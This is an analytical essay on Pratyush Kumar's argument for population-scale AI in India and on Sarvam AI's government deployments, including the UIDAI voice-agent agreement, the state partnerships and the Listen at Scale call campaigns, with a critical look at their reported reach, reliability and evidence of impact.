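# Pratyush Kumar on population-scale AI and Sarvam's government deployments

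## Kumar's argument for AI that serves the whole population

Pratyush Kumar is an Indian computer scientist and a co-founder of Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that builds AI models for Indian languages. He studied electrical engineering at IIT Bombay, earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2014, worked at IBM Research and Microsoft Research, and taught at IIT Madras from 2018 to 2021, according to NDTV's *Meet Pratyush Kumar, Co-Brain Of Sarvam AI* (2026). He also co-founded AI4Bharat, a research group formed at IIT Madras in 2019. The group made its own datasets, test sets and models for Indian languages rather than hope that systems trained mostly on English would pick them up by accident, according to AJuniorVC's *Can $1.5B Sarvam be India's Intelligence Infrastructure?*

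According to Sarvam AI, Kumar and Vivek Raghavan founded the company in August 2023. Raghavan came from Aadhaar, the biometric identity system that gives each enrolled resident of India a 12-digit number. A bank or welfare office can use the system to check whether a person's fingerprint matches that number. A government body, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), runs the system, and Raghavan was its chief product manager and biometric architect, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment*. Indians call systems like Aadhaar digital public infrastructure, because governments and companies build their own services on top of them. Another such system is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people send money by phone between bank accounts, even at different banks.

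The founders' interest in Aadhaar and UPI starts with the systems' size. By December 2023, Aadhaar had handled 97 billion identity checks and UPI was carrying 11 billion payments a month, according to *Sarvam's Mission to Build a UPI for AI* (2023), a post by Peak XV, one of Sarvam's investors. Peak XV recalls that the founders asked at their first meeting what it would take to build "a UPI for AI". Raghavan also draws a lesson about ownership. In Business Today's *There's no reason we can't do these things in India* (2026), he said that foreign companies owned the standards for identity systems before Aadhaar, and that Indian engineers replaced them with open ones. In the same joint interview, Kumar described Aadhaar and UPI as cases where India managed to make a technology accessible to everyone.

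In Sarvam AI's December 2023 funding announcement, Raghavan and two investors used the phrase "population scale", while Kumar talked about the company's name, which is Sanskrit for "all". By February 2026 Kumar was using the phrase too.

### The steps of the argument

Kumar has made his argument in parts, across interviews and conference talks. Many of these took place around the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, where Sarvam launched two of its own language models.

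1. Useful models are getting cheaper to build, so a handful of companies will not own them all. "We are in a deflationary world of AI itself," Kumar said in an interview published on 20 February 2026. The "moats" that would leave language models to a couple of firms "are not there", he added, as Padmanabhan (2026), in *Sarvam AI can train competitive models*, reported.

2. The harder problem is getting people to use them. On 19 February Kumar told Business Today that the step worth working on is the one from "I trained a model" to using it "at population scale". By September Kumar was predicting that India would lead in adoption over the next decade, at prices a billion users could afford, according to Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026).

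3. For most Indians the way in is speech. Typing Indian languages "is not something that comes naturally", Kumar said in the 19 February interview, and voice is "a natural medium". His examples were a student with a question about a lesson and a village farmer asking about government schemes.

4. India already has public systems with enormous reach, and AI should spread as they did. At an NDTV summit in February Kumar conceded that the country's physical infrastructure falls short but called its digital infrastructure "top class", a base for a public-good version of AI, as NDTV reported. In March came the shorter form, in the joint interview: "AI must follow that template."

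5. Models improve through use, so developers should put them into use early. Feedback from users now sharpens a model in months where it once took years, Kumar argued at the same summit, and to innovate "you need to put technology out there". NDTV's *India A Hard Benchmark For What AI Needs To Get Right* took its title from his companion point, that India's languages and diversity make it an unusually severe test.

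The claim about cost holds up in a modest form. Raghavan put the money behind Sarvam's models at $25–30 million, compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that the leading companies have spent. But he also said that Sarvam could not have built them without the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that gave it computing power at concessional rates, and he acknowledged that the leading companies are clearly ahead. So a small team with state help can train a useful model, but it is much less certain that it can keep up with the best. Jaspreet Bindra, the founder of AI & Beyond, praised the achievement to Business Today but added that "sometimes we take too much pride in frugality". Kumar's argument may not require Sarvam to match the leading companies, because a helpline that answers questions about pensions can probably manage with a less capable model.

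Kumar says least about what a government would gain. The farmer's question about schemes is an example of a better link between state and citizen, but Kumar does not develop the point much. *The Sarvam Moment* goes further, in a passage built around Raghavan's remarks, and says voice systems could help agencies deliver welfare, take complaints and learn what citizens need. It also calls this work a source of revenue. In an interview with Business Today (2026), Raghavan described free foreign AI services as "dumping" and wanted the government to be an early customer for Indian ones. That is an argument for supporting an industry, which is separate from the claim that citizens would get better service. The government has also adopted the founders' vocabulary. A February 2026 note from its press office, the Press Information Bureau, presents Sarvam's partnerships with Indian states as a way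 to deploy domestic AI infrastructure "at population scale".

The comparison with Aadhaar and UPI works well for distribution, since both systems spread because many other services could plug into them, but it is weaker for quality. An operator can count the errors in those systems because a fingerprint either matches the stored record or doesn't, and a payment either arrives or fails. A spoken answer about who qualifies for a benefit can be fluent and plausible but wrong, and neither the caller nor the agency may notice. Ownership also differs, since UIDAI is a public authority and Sarvam is a private company with investors, though Sarvam has reduced that difference a little by releasing its two models openly.

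### Risk and values

Kumar usually mentions risk only briefly, in conversations about other subjects. At the NDTV summit he said that the technology is moving faster than institutions and countries can absorb, and that "we are going to have trouble adapting to this". On jobs, he said only that the shape of the disruption would become clear with time. He said the benefits could be transformative if human welfare stays at the centre, echoing the summit's theme of welfare and happiness for all. He did not say what an institution should do if it cannot keep up, an awkward omission given that government departments are among the intended customers.

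He was more specific about values. Kumar told Padmanabhan that a language model "is a product of the data" and gets its knowledge, inclinations and biases from it. He said developers first show the model the world's knowledge, then align it "to the values you consider important", which in practice means further training on examples and ratings of good and bad answers. This is a fair short description of how companies make such models, but it leaves open who "you" is. In a consumer app, the company chooses the values, and users who dislike the result can go elsewhere. A state helpline's values could be chosen by the company, the department or the legislature, and Kumar does not say which. Peak XV, an investor in Sarvam, wrote in 2023 that the Indian community would control the steering of Sarvam's models, but did not explain how.

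Kumar's most direct comments on the dangers of AI, made on 26 September 2026, concern attackers. "This is a weapon system now," he said of AI in the hands of rogue users, according to Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*. He called for a "defence layer", asked government and start-ups to take cybersecurity seriously, and warned that things could "go the other way if not regulated". He also said India should accelerate. Seven months earlier, he had told the AI Impact Summit that the fairest course is to make AI available to all and "not gate it with too many things", as Business Today (2026) reported. These positions are compatible if regulation targets attackers and ordinary users keep open access, but both groups can use the same model, and Kumar did not say where to restrict access.

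Kumar does not set a reliability standard for public services in any of these remarks. He does not say what error rate would be too high for a department to deploy a system, or when a caller must reach a human. He comes closest in the March interview, where he expected 2026 to bring "more reliable ways of looking at deployments", but he was talking about companies.

### Do the models have to be Indian?

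None of the five steps, taken alone, requires a model trained by Indians. Voice access, public systems and feedback from users would all work with a foreign model if it handled Marathi or Odia well and somebody in India could adapt it. The claim about falling costs even weakens the case for an Indian model, since a country has less need to make its own when models are cheap and freely available. Industry experts had taken a similar view after ChatGPT appeared, telling Indian start-ups to leave language models to others and build applications for health care, agriculture or education, according to Outlook Business' *Changemakers 2024*.

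Sarvam later supplied the best evidence for this objection when it launched Token Factory on 16 November 2026. The service runs AI models on servers in India and charges customers by the amount of text processed. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, all Chinese, and Google's Gemma in the catalogue beside Sarvam's own model. In *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, Bordoloi (2026) counted six Chinese models and one of Sarvam's among the eight, and defended the service as a practical way to fund research. Many Indians online were angry that a company with public backing for a domestic model was selling foreign ones. According to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), a Bloomberg report, Kumar answered that "we haven't changed our motto", that Sarvam continues to build models for India, and that selling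 access brings in the money needed to build them. Raghavan said in the same interview that private investors paid for the chips and that customers' data stays in the country.

Raghavan's point about data is sound, and it weakens the case for Indian-built models. A Chinese model running on an Indian server would keep citizens' records in the country about as well as Sarvam's own model would. Kumar had also stressed location in September, when he called for data centres beyond the reach of the US Patriot Act.

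His better reply is that a foreign supplier can take its model away. In June 2026, after action by the US government, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model worldwide, and Indian companies that had built their work around Anthropic's models had no say. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* quotes the policy expert Prasanto Roy: "American AI models are bound to American geopolitics." In Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026), Kumar called the episode "a good instigation" for more people to see the need for sovereignty. This is a strong argument against renting a model that runs on a foreign company's servers. It is weaker against open-weight models, such as those Token Factory hosts, because nobody can easily recall a file that an Indian operator has already copied.

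The remaining arguments for training models in India concern future access and the choice of training data. A foreign lab can stop releasing its models openly, which would leave a country that has never trained one with only the old versions. And if a model's tendencies come from its data, as Kumar says, then whoever picks the data has already shaped much of the model's behavior before any Indian team begins to adapt it. Kumar told Business Today that Sarvam measures itself by how much of the knowledge needed to build a competitive model it holds in-house. These are good reasons for India to keep at least one team that can train models from scratch, but they don't show that a pension office needs to use that team's model this year if another one answers better in Odia.

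Raghavan uses much stronger language than Kumar. In the March interview, he warned that India may become a "digital colony", and he repeated the warning in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), which appeared the day after Token Factory opened. Critics Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan make a more concrete demand in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, arguing that a company that takes public support must answer for the capabilities it was expected to develop. However, they think the larger fault lies in a policy that picks champions without building an industry around them.

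### Early deployment where people cannot leave

The idea that models improve through use comes from consumer software. It works there because a person who gets a bad answer from a chat app complains or switches to a rival, and the company learns something either way. But suppose a widow in a village in Maharashtra rings a state helpline and is wrongly told that she does not qualify for a pension. She cannot switch to another government, and she may never find out that the answer was wrong. If she doesn't, she loses the money and the developers receive no correction. Callers whose dialect the system misunderstands will also tend to hang up early, so the data will come mostly from people the system already serves well.

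Kumar could make a serious reply, and he has already stated parts of it. Developers cannot get this knowledge in a laboratory. He told the AI Impact Summit that test sets have to capture people's own experience, including their voice, context and vocabulary, and he told Padmanabhan that systems must cope with many languages and with noise. Such tests need recordings of real people on real phones. Delay also harms people, because somebody who cannot type in her own language and lives a day's journey from the district office gets very little from the present arrangements. A helpline that is right most of the time could leave her better off than no helpline.

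That reply is convincing for reminders, general information about a scheme, or a call asking whether a benefit arrived, where a mistake does little harm and the citizen can still go to the office. It is not convincing for a system that decides a claim or replaces the counter where a person could have argued. Kumar does not make this distinction in his published remarks. Making it would mean testing a system before it goes live and keeping it off some services until it passes, which is the kind of gate he has said he would rather have few of.

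## What the agreements with Aadhaar and other government bodies provide

UIDAI has gone further with Sarvam than any other government body, and their agreement is the best documented of Sarvam's public deals. Documents of this kind are good evidence of what the parties agreed and who controls the result. But officials and companies usually write them before many people have used the system, and both have reasons to describe it favorably, so they are poor evidence of how well it works.

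### The UIDAI agreement, term by term

The agreement took effect on 18 March 2025, and its terms appear in the Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI partners with indigenous GenAI Company Sarvam AI to enhance user experience* (2025). Sarvam supplies voice agents, programs that hold a spoken conversation, usually by phone. They ask Aadhaar holders how an enrolment or update went, and in particular whether anyone overcharged them. An operator who overcharges is hard to catch because often the only witness is the person who paid, so asking that person soon afterwards is sensible. It is also a fairly safe use of AI. If the software mishears an answer, UIDAI loses one piece of feedback without any harm to the resident, though an honest operator could suffer if nobody checks a mistaken complaint.

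The software also warns people when a request to check their identity looks suspicious. Its error rate matters a great deal because UIDAI is preparing to handle 300 million identity checks a day, according to Business Standard's *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day* (2026). At that volume, wrongly flagging one check in 100,000 would produce 3,000 false warnings daily. PIB gives no rate for false alarms or missed frauds. UIDAI doesn't seem to consider the problem solved, since it still had AI-based fraud detection on its ten-year technology roadmap in September 2026. Digital India reports that UIDAI also has a five-year agreement with the Indian Statistical Institute, a public research body, that covers fraud and anomaly detection.

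The agreement covers ten languages: Hindi, English, Telugu, Tamil, Marathi, Gujarati, Kannada, Odia, Punjabi and Malayalam. Bengali, India's second most spoken language, is missing. UIDAI promised more languages "in coming months", but the government still gave the number as ten in PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (February 2026).

The system runs on UIDAI's own premises, on air-gapped computers, which are cut off from outside networks so that data cannot leave through them. UIDAI owns "the solution". This arrangement protects UIDAI from the kind of sudden withdrawal that hit Anthropic's Indian customers in June 2026. It is unclear whether "the solution" includes the trained models or only the system that Sarvam assembled around them. If it covers only the system, UIDAI would still need Sarvam's permission to adapt the models. In either case, it would need engineers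 who know how to adapt them.

The term was one year, with a possible extension of one more. The first year ended in March 2026, and neither UIDAI nor Sarvam appears to have announced an extension, though they may well have agreed to one without announcing it. NVIDIA's customer story *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* describes UIDAI's use of the system in the present tense. The story mentions models Sarvam launched in February 2026, but NVIDIA could have written it before the first year ended. If the parties did extend the agreement, the second year ends in March 2027.

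PIB calls the agreement a memorandum of understanding (MoU), which usually commits the parties to less than a full contract does. The published terms include no price or accuracy target, and they don't specify when a call must pass to a human. Pratyush Kumar does not appear in the release. The Kumar it quotes is Bhuvnesh Kumar, UIDAI's chief executive, and the company's statement, about AI's potential "to drive public good", comes from Vivek Raghavan.

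### Volunteers in place of a tender

UIDAI says its volunteer policy made the system possible. Volunteers from Sarvam worked with staff at UIDAI's Technology Centre in Bengaluru to develop and install it, and PIB mentions no tender.

The volunteer policy predates Sarvam. Under UIDAI's *Guidelines for recruitment of Volunteers* (2011), a volunteer worked without pay from UIDAI and signed a confidentiality agreement. UIDAI also had to make sure that the volunteer's other work, paid or unpaid, created no conflict of interest. UIDAI issued new guidelines in 2022. The 2011 rules seem to have been written for individual experts, not for a company that sends its staff to build a product inside UIDAI.

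Raghavan was a volunteer too. UIDAI's *Volunteers/Sabbatical* page lists him as a technology adviser at the same Bengaluru centre until 22 February 2025, 24 days before the agreement took effect and about eighteen months after he co-founded Sarvam. Conflict-of-interest checks exist for situations like this, and UIDAI did not mention the advisory post in the release or explain how it had dealt with it. The dates do not show that he had any part in UIDAI's decision, and his long service on Aadhaar is an innocent reason for UIDAI to trust his company.

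The objection is that a private company gained a role in the national identity system without having to compete for it. UIDAI can reasonably answer that it paid the volunteers no wages, owns the result, and committed itself for only a year. A tender also works badly when the buyer does not yet know what to ask for, which was probably true of AI phone calls in early 2025. These reasons seem enough to justify a trial, but they are much weaker grounds for a service for tens of millions of people, because by then Sarvam has gained experience and a famous customer that its rivals had no chance to win, and nobody outside has compared its system with theirs.

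UIDAI's earlier procurement record makes the question more important. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), asked for the files on a contract with HCL Infosystems worth ₹1,978.62 crore (a crore is 10 million). CAG reported in 2021 that UIDAI refused to hand over the tender and contract files, citing confidentiality, and later supplied only those on invoices and payments. An opinion article in Mainstream Weekly cites UIDAI's reply to an information request as showing that it had awarded ₹13,663.22 crore of contracts without tenders by 2015. Both cases predate Sarvam.

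Sarvam is not UIDAI's only supplier. In an October press release, Daffodil Software (2026) presented Udai, a talking mascot that answers questions about Aadhaar in 11 languages, including Bengali. Daffodil plans to put it in Aadhaar centres first, then on UIDAI's website and app, where it would replace a text chatbot that Daffodil also built. So another company has the UIDAI job closest to Kumar's picture of a citizen asking the state a question.

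### How a call can run inside an air gap

A phone call has to cross an outside network, so an air-gapped phone service is close to a contradiction. Neither UIDAI nor Sarvam has explained in its account of the system how the phone lines reach it. The likely arrangement, judging from the parts they do describe and from how voice agents normally work, is this:

1. UIDAI selects people to call, perhaps from its records of recent updates, and a program inside its network dials them. Neither party describes how UIDAI makes the selection or whether residents can decline future calls.

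2. The call goes out through a gateway, a machine with the telephone network on one side and UIDAI's computers on the other. If the air gap is to mean much, the gateway must carry only voices and the signals that start and end calls. This is the least documented part of the system.

3. Speech recognition software turns the resident's words into text. Ordinary phone lines carry a narrow band of sound, which makes similar consonants hard to tell apart, and many Indians mix two languages in a sentence. According to PIB, Sarvam's Saaras model handles both phone audio and mixed speech.

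4. A language model composes a reply, while other software keeps the conversation to its purpose. Sarvam places all of this inside UIDAI's network but does not specify which model it uses or whether the model can look up a resident's record.

5. Another model turns the reply into speech, and the gateway sends it back down the line.

6. The system stores what it learned, and an official presumably reads it. How long UIDAI keeps the recordings, and who follows up a report of overcharging, are not public.

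The air gap protects residents from some serious dangers. An attacker on the internet has no direct route to the records, and Sarvam cannot copy conversations to its own servers to train other products. But the air gap does not protect calls outside the gateway, where they travel over an ordinary phone network, and it does not stop an insider with access to the machines.

A model that misstates a rule will do so just as fluently on an air-gapped computer. Residents may also find the calls unwelcome, or someone else in the household may answer a shared phone and hear about their pension. Fraud alerts are a particular problem because a swindler would imitate just this kind of sudden automated call about suspicious activity on your Aadhaar. The more UIDAI accustoms people to such calls, the more easily criminals can copy them, unless it also gives residents a simple way to check who is calling.

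Kumar argues that models improve through use, but sealing the system also makes that harder. If no data leaves UIDAI, the mistakes in these calls can improve the system only when someone studies them on UIDAI's premises. Sarvam advertises logs and audit trails for its AI agents generally, and such a log would help. It is unknown whether UIDAI keeps one for these calls and has people reading it.

### Four crore people or the whole country

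Sarvam's later, undated case study, *Aadhaar activates voice agents for 4 crore Indians*, adds two uses to those in the 2025 release. One concerns the life certificate, which pensioners must submit regularly to prove they are alive and keep receiving their pensions. The other is confirming the age of people over 70.

These uses carry more risk than asking whether an operator overcharged. A pensioner whose life certificate fails may stop being paid. The case study is inconsistent about what the voice agent does. One passage describes giving out information about the Aadhaar app and the certificate, along with "application and verification". Another describes pensioners submitting the certificate "digitally through voice". The agent cannot take a fingerprint over the phone, so it may only be guiding people through an app that checks their identity in the usual way. That would be much safer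 than letting the agent decide whether the caller was alive, or old enough.

The number of people is also unclear. Sarvam first gives 4 crore, or 40 million, as the number of citizens UIDAI needed to reach, then displays the same figure as "residents served", and finally writes of "4-6 crore residents across these use cases". A target, a count of people called and a count of people who finished what they were trying to do could differ greatly. Since the data stays inside UIDAI, any real count must have come from UIDAI, but the case study doesn't give the period it covers or the method used. It also doesn't report how many calls people answered or completed, or how often the agent was wrong.

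Even if Sarvam's figure is accurate, it is a small part of the country. Aadhaar had about 134 crore live holders in March 2026, according to Digital India's *Archive Press Releases*, so 4 crore is about 3 per cent of them and 6 crore about 4.5 per cent. Yet NVIDIA, which supplies the chips that Sarvam uses, claims that UIDAI's system delivers voice feedback and fraud alerts "to India's entire population". On the same page, Pratyush Kumar describes Sarvam as delivering voice AI "to over a billion people". The most charitable explanation is that fraud software monitoring every identity check would in a sense cover every Aadhaar holder, even if it phoned very few of them. But that shouldn't count as a billion people using AI. Sarvam's smaller figure is more believable, and 40 million people would still be a remarkable number for one voice system.

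The system is probably running, though the documents disagree slightly about when it began. PIB wrote in March 2025 that Sarvam "has delivered" it, then in February 2026 that it "will operate" within UIDAI's infrastructure, probably because of loose drafting. Bhuvnesh Kumar, who would know, calls it "this deployment" in Sarvam's case study. He endorses it for being air-gapped and running on infrastructure that UIDAI controls, but does not comment on how accurate the calls are.

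### The states and the armed forces

Apart from the calling campaigns that some state governments have run, Sarvam's other large public agreements are at earlier stages.

Odisha's project has only been announced so far. The state signed an MoU with Sarvam on 6 February 2026 for a computing centre that would draw 50 megawatts. India TV's *Odisha to establish Sovereign AI Park* (2026) put the investment at $2.3 billion and the equipment at around 25,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI models. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Announces Sovereign AI Partnerships with Indian States* (2026) proposed using the centre for safety monitoring at industrial sites and Odia-to-English voice tools for young job-seekers, and selling capacity to other states. In July, a second MoU brought in the IT company HCLTech, which plans a ₹14,257 crore data centre in the park, partly funded by the state, according to The Pioneer's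 *Odisha* (2026). The partners had still not disclosed the data centre's capacity, power supply or opening date, and BTW Media's *HCLTech plans AI data centre in Odisha* described the project as "several steps short of construction".

Tamil Nadu's plan is closer to what Kumar describes in his talks. Padmanabhan (2026) reported in *Tamil Nadu, Sarvam AI sign Rs 10,000 crore MoU* that the state signed an MoU for a ₹10,000 crore park in January 2026. Sarvam and IIT Madras are to build it around a 20-megawatt data centre. Sarvam also promises a 24-hour farming adviser for 79 lakh (7.9 million) households and a single helpline for welfare and public services. The state's industries minister, T.R.B. Rajaa, spoke of people in rural tribal areas using voice to ask about benefits and pursue grievances. Pratyush Kumar said the park would help AI move "from experimentation to real-world impact", according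 to Deccan Herald's *Sarvam AI to invest Rs 10k crore for sovereign AI park* (2026). These were all still plans. A helpline needs far less than a data centre, so the state could test one with a few thousand callers long before the data centre is finished.

Maharashtra went further in August 2026 and approved an existing product, Sarvam's Indus workspace, for about 2,500 officials. They will use it to draft notes and replies, research policy, translate and summarise documents, analyse data and make scanned records searchable. It works in 22 languages, according to Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* (2026). Sarvam told the magazine that the data will stay in India and that the state will be able to inspect the systems. The approval does not show that officials have begun to use Indus, or that they like it. One advantage over an automated call is that an official who knows the rules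 can correct a bad draft before it reaches a citizen. How often officials do so will depend on how busy they are, and a wrong summary of a scheme that is signed unread could do as much harm as a wrong answer on the phone.

In October 2026 Sarvam also announced a five-year agreement with the Ministry of Defence, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). Prokerala's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) lists decision support and target acquisition among the ministry's priorities, with humans overseeing operational decisions. The agreement is not for a service to citizens, so it has no bearing on whether AI helps them deal with the state.

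### Critics of Aadhaar

No prominent critic seems to have examined Sarvam's UIDAI system. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan name the company, but their complaint is about public support and Chinese models. The people who have written most about Aadhaar's failures discuss the identity system in general, and their criticisms apply to Sarvam's work only where its voice agents inherit the same problems.

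Exclusion is the most serious of these. Moneylife's *Aadhaar Is a Flawed, Risky Model for Digital ID* (2025) reported on "Beware of Aadhaar", a statement issued in December 2025 by 54 civil society groups and 201 individuals. The signatories described fingerprint checks that fail for elderly people and manual workers, records that are nearly impossible to correct, and poor households losing rations, pensions and wages as a result. They also complained that UIDAI makes rules "without any serious feedback from affected people".

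Sarvam's calls could partly address that last complaint, since they were originally meant to collect feedback, but UIDAI would have to publish the feedback or at least show that it had acted on it. Completing a life certificate at home would also spare some frail people a journey. But the calls would miss many of the people the critics have in mind, including those who never managed to enrol and those whose Aadhaar record has the wrong phone number.

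Complaints about oversight go back further. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) objected that UIDAI was both the custodian and the regulator of Aadhaar data, and the 2025 signatories add that Parliament dropped a provision for parliamentary scrutiny of UIDAI from the final Aadhaar Act. India has since passed a general data protection law, but the concern applies fairly directly to the voice agents. UIDAI owns the system, holds all the call records and is the only body able to count the system's mistakes. The air gap that protects the data also keeps out independent testers unless UIDAI invites them in. UIDAI could let an auditor place test calls and publish the error rate without releasing anybody's records.

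Other critics worry about the companies. In *Public Infrastructure and Private Surveillance in India’s Aadhaar System*, Huynh (2025) examined HyperVerge, a face-recognition firm that provides Aadhaar-linked identity checks and whose privacy policy lets it train models on users' personal information. Huynh argued that most people who consent to such a check don't know that an outside AI company is involved. In a piece for the AI Now Institute, the lawyer Usha Ramanathan makes the broader charge that business sells technology in the name of the poor and keeps the profits. Huynh's concern applies less to Sarvam's arrangement than to HyperVerge's, provided the air gap works as UIDAI describes it, because Sarvam brings its model to the data and takes no data away. Ramanathan's criticism is harder to set aside, since Sarvam uses the Aadhaar project to advertise for more customers.

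Huynh also reports that UIDAI and the IT ministry vet the firms that apply for access, and that government bodies still carry out more than half of all Aadhaar checks. Ritul Gaur, a digital identity expert, told Huynh that the most immediate risk was technology that works poorly, as when a bad camera or a weak connection makes a face check fail and the person goes without a service. Voice agents can also fail, for example because of a crackling line or an unfamiliar accent, and a pensioner over 70 who is hard of hearing is more likely than most people to have these problems.

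## What Sarvam's calls to citizens reported about reach and reliability

UIDAI has published no results from its calls, so the fullest public record of Sarvam's voice agents comes from another programme, Listen at Scale. For 31 days in January and February 2026, twenty organisations, including state governments, national agencies and charities, used the agents to phone citizens about subjects such as health insurance, seed deliveries and jobs. The EkStep Foundation, a non-profit that builds shared digital tools for education and public services, hosted the programme and gave each organisation 5 lakh (500,000) minutes of calls. Sarvam supplied the technology, and AI4Bharat agreed to study the results.

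The organisations used over 74 lakh minutes and connected with about 50 lakh people, or about a minute and a half each, according to Sarvam AI's *Listen at Scale* (2026). These totals are believable, because a phone system logs its calls automatically and the individual campaigns add up to roughly 50 lakh. The partners had more freedom in describing what the calls achieved, since they both ran the programme and wrote the account of it. In the largest campaign, Uttar Pradesh's agents held 15.5 lakh conversations to check family records and find out what kept households from linking their ration cards, but the partners report only the number of conversations and not what they achieved.

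An analysis by AI4Bharat could have filled such gaps, but the group does not appear to have published one in the ten months since. The five documents that EkStep Foundation offers to organisations that want to start using voice AI do not include one. People could still question the independence of such an analysis, because Pratyush Kumar co-founded AI4Bharat.

### From a dialled number to a finished conversation

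In the disability campaign, Sarvam's agents made over 14 lakh calls to find people with disabilities, ask what they needed and enter them in ONEST, a network that matches people with jobs and support. About 4.2 lakh people picked up, and the agents completed 51,000 profiles, which is 12 per cent of the people who picked up and about 3.6 per cent of all calls.

The partners instead highlight an 83 per cent rate of "meaningful" engagement, meaning calls that lasted more than 15 seconds. The agent needs much of that time to greet the person, explain who is calling and ask for consent, so somebody who listens and then declines could count. Most conversations must have been short, since the campaign's 2.8 lakh minutes, spread over 4.2 lakh people, average 40 seconds each. In their summary, the partners also write of "successfully profiling over 4.14 lakh persons with disabilities", which is eight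 times the number of profiles and seems to include nearly everyone who picked up.

The partners estimate that a field worker reaches 10 to 15 individuals a day, so one worker would have needed at least 3,400 days to complete 51,000 profiles. The agents recorded over 45,000 requests for assistive devices and 31,000 for financial aid, but the partners do not report how many people received either. A phone survey will tend to miss people who are deaf or cannot speak clearly, unless a relative answers for them, so the resulting register will understate their needs.

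Other campaigns lost people at very different rates, as Sarvam AI's figures show:

| Campaign | Calls | People connected | Furthest result reported | Share of people connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance for people over 70 | 25.7 lakh | 14 lakh | 2.3 lakh willing to enrol | 16% |
| Disability profiles | 14 lakh | 4.2 lakh | 51,000 profiles | 12% |
| Seeds and farm inputs, Odisha | 1.1 lakh | 31,000 | 13,000 completed surveys | 42% |
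| National budget, run by the non-profit Civis | 1 lakh | 59,000 | 1,300 reported satisfaction | 2% |

Farmers in Odisha probably stayed on the line because the questions were easy. They could say in a few words whether the seed had arrived, whereas an interview about disability and household money is long and covers private matters.

Percentages from late in a call are easy to misread because few people are left to answer. The partners report that 53 per cent of people in the budget campaign wanted to take part in further policy discussions, but elsewhere they say 542 people were interested in deeper engagement. If both figures come from the same question, only about 1,000 of the 59,000 people got far enough to answer it. The figures from Maharashtra's calls about its government service centres have the same problem. Over 25,000 people said they had needed several visits to get a service.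 That is 5 per cent of the 4.9 lakh conversations that the partners count as meaningful, but 47 per cent of the 53,000 that produced detailed feedback. A department would consider the problem much more serious at 47 per cent than at 5 per cent, but the partners do not say how many people the agent asked.

Sattva's *What We Learned*, which describes separate voice AI pilots in India, reports dropout more openly. Sattva tried to call 6,000 people to check on a skills programme. About 4,000 answered, and 806 finished the survey. In smaller pilots, 51 of 100 scholarship students finished, compared with 13 of 100 former apprentices. The students knew that a call was coming and were still in touch with the organisation behind the scholarship, whereas the apprentices' programme had ended six months earlier. Texting people in advance might therefore help a government department more than improving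 the voice would.

### The rise in health insurance enrolment

The most impressive result in Listen at Scale came from a campaign for the National Health Authority (NHA), which runs India's public health insurance and wanted more people aged 70 and over to join a free scheme. Sarvam AI's *NHA reached 1.4 million citizens to drive scheme awareness* reports that Sarvam's agents reached over 14 lakh people in six days, with calls averaging 45 seconds. Average daily enrolments in the target states rose 42 per cent, from 8,700 over the previous 30 days to 12,400 during the campaign.

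Nobody knows how many people would have enrolled that week without the calls, so it is unclear whether the calls caused the rise. States may have held enrolment camps on the same days, or officials may have cleared a backlog of applications. The NHA may also have timed the calls to coincide with a wider push for the scheme, which could explain much of the increase. Sarvam concedes that the figures "reflect correlation rather than direct causation", though it thinks the campaign played a meaningful part.

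Sarvam's own numbers give some reason to think that enrolment was already climbing. The company counted 74,400 enrolments in the campaign week and 57,100 in the week before, a rise of only 30 per cent. If both totals cover six days, the earlier week averaged about 9,500 a day, which is above the 30-day average. The increase also ranged from 53 per cent in Uttar Pradesh to 112 per cent in Punjab, so local conditions probably mattered.

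If the calls caused the whole rise, which is a generous assumption, they would have brought in about 22,000 extra people during the six days, or 1.6 per cent of those reached. They may have brought in more later, since people had to enrol in person. That would be a good result for a 45-second call about free health cover.

The NHA could have found out at little cost. It had more than 3 crore eligible people to inform and could call only some of them in six days. If it had chosen those people at random, it could have used its own records to compare enrolment among the people it called and those it didn't. J-PAL's *The Impact of Outreach and Assistance from Navigators on Medicaid Renewals* describes a very similar study in Wisconsin of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Everyone in the study received written reminders, and a randomly chosen group also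 got a pre-recorded call. When an interim analysis found that the call increased renewals, the researchers extended it to everyone.

That trial also suggests a tougher test for Sarvam, which is to compare its voice agents with recorded messages. A recording is simpler, so an agent has to do better to justify its added complexity. In another randomised trial, *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients*, plain automated calls produced the equivalent of 19,000 extra completed appointments per million. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," the computer scientist Sharath Chandra Guntuku said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026). In Guntuku's trial, text chatbots made hesitant parents more willing to vaccinate their children, but no more so than ordinary written material did.

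No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover Sarvam's agents, and few cover conversational calls by any public service. Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, randomly assigned Australian heart patients to receive AI calls after leaving hospital, mainly to learn whether such calls were feasible. PxD's *PaddyAI A/B test comparing engagement metrics for AI-enabled IVR advisories* describes a trial involving the Coffee Board of India and 28,796 farmers in Karnataka, but the trial compared AI and human versions of recorded advice and involved no conversation. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) reports on an Indian maternal health programme in which AI chose which mothers human staff should phone. The researchers checked whether the mothers took iron or calcium supplements afterwards, a much better measure of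 a health call than its length, and found a significant improvement.

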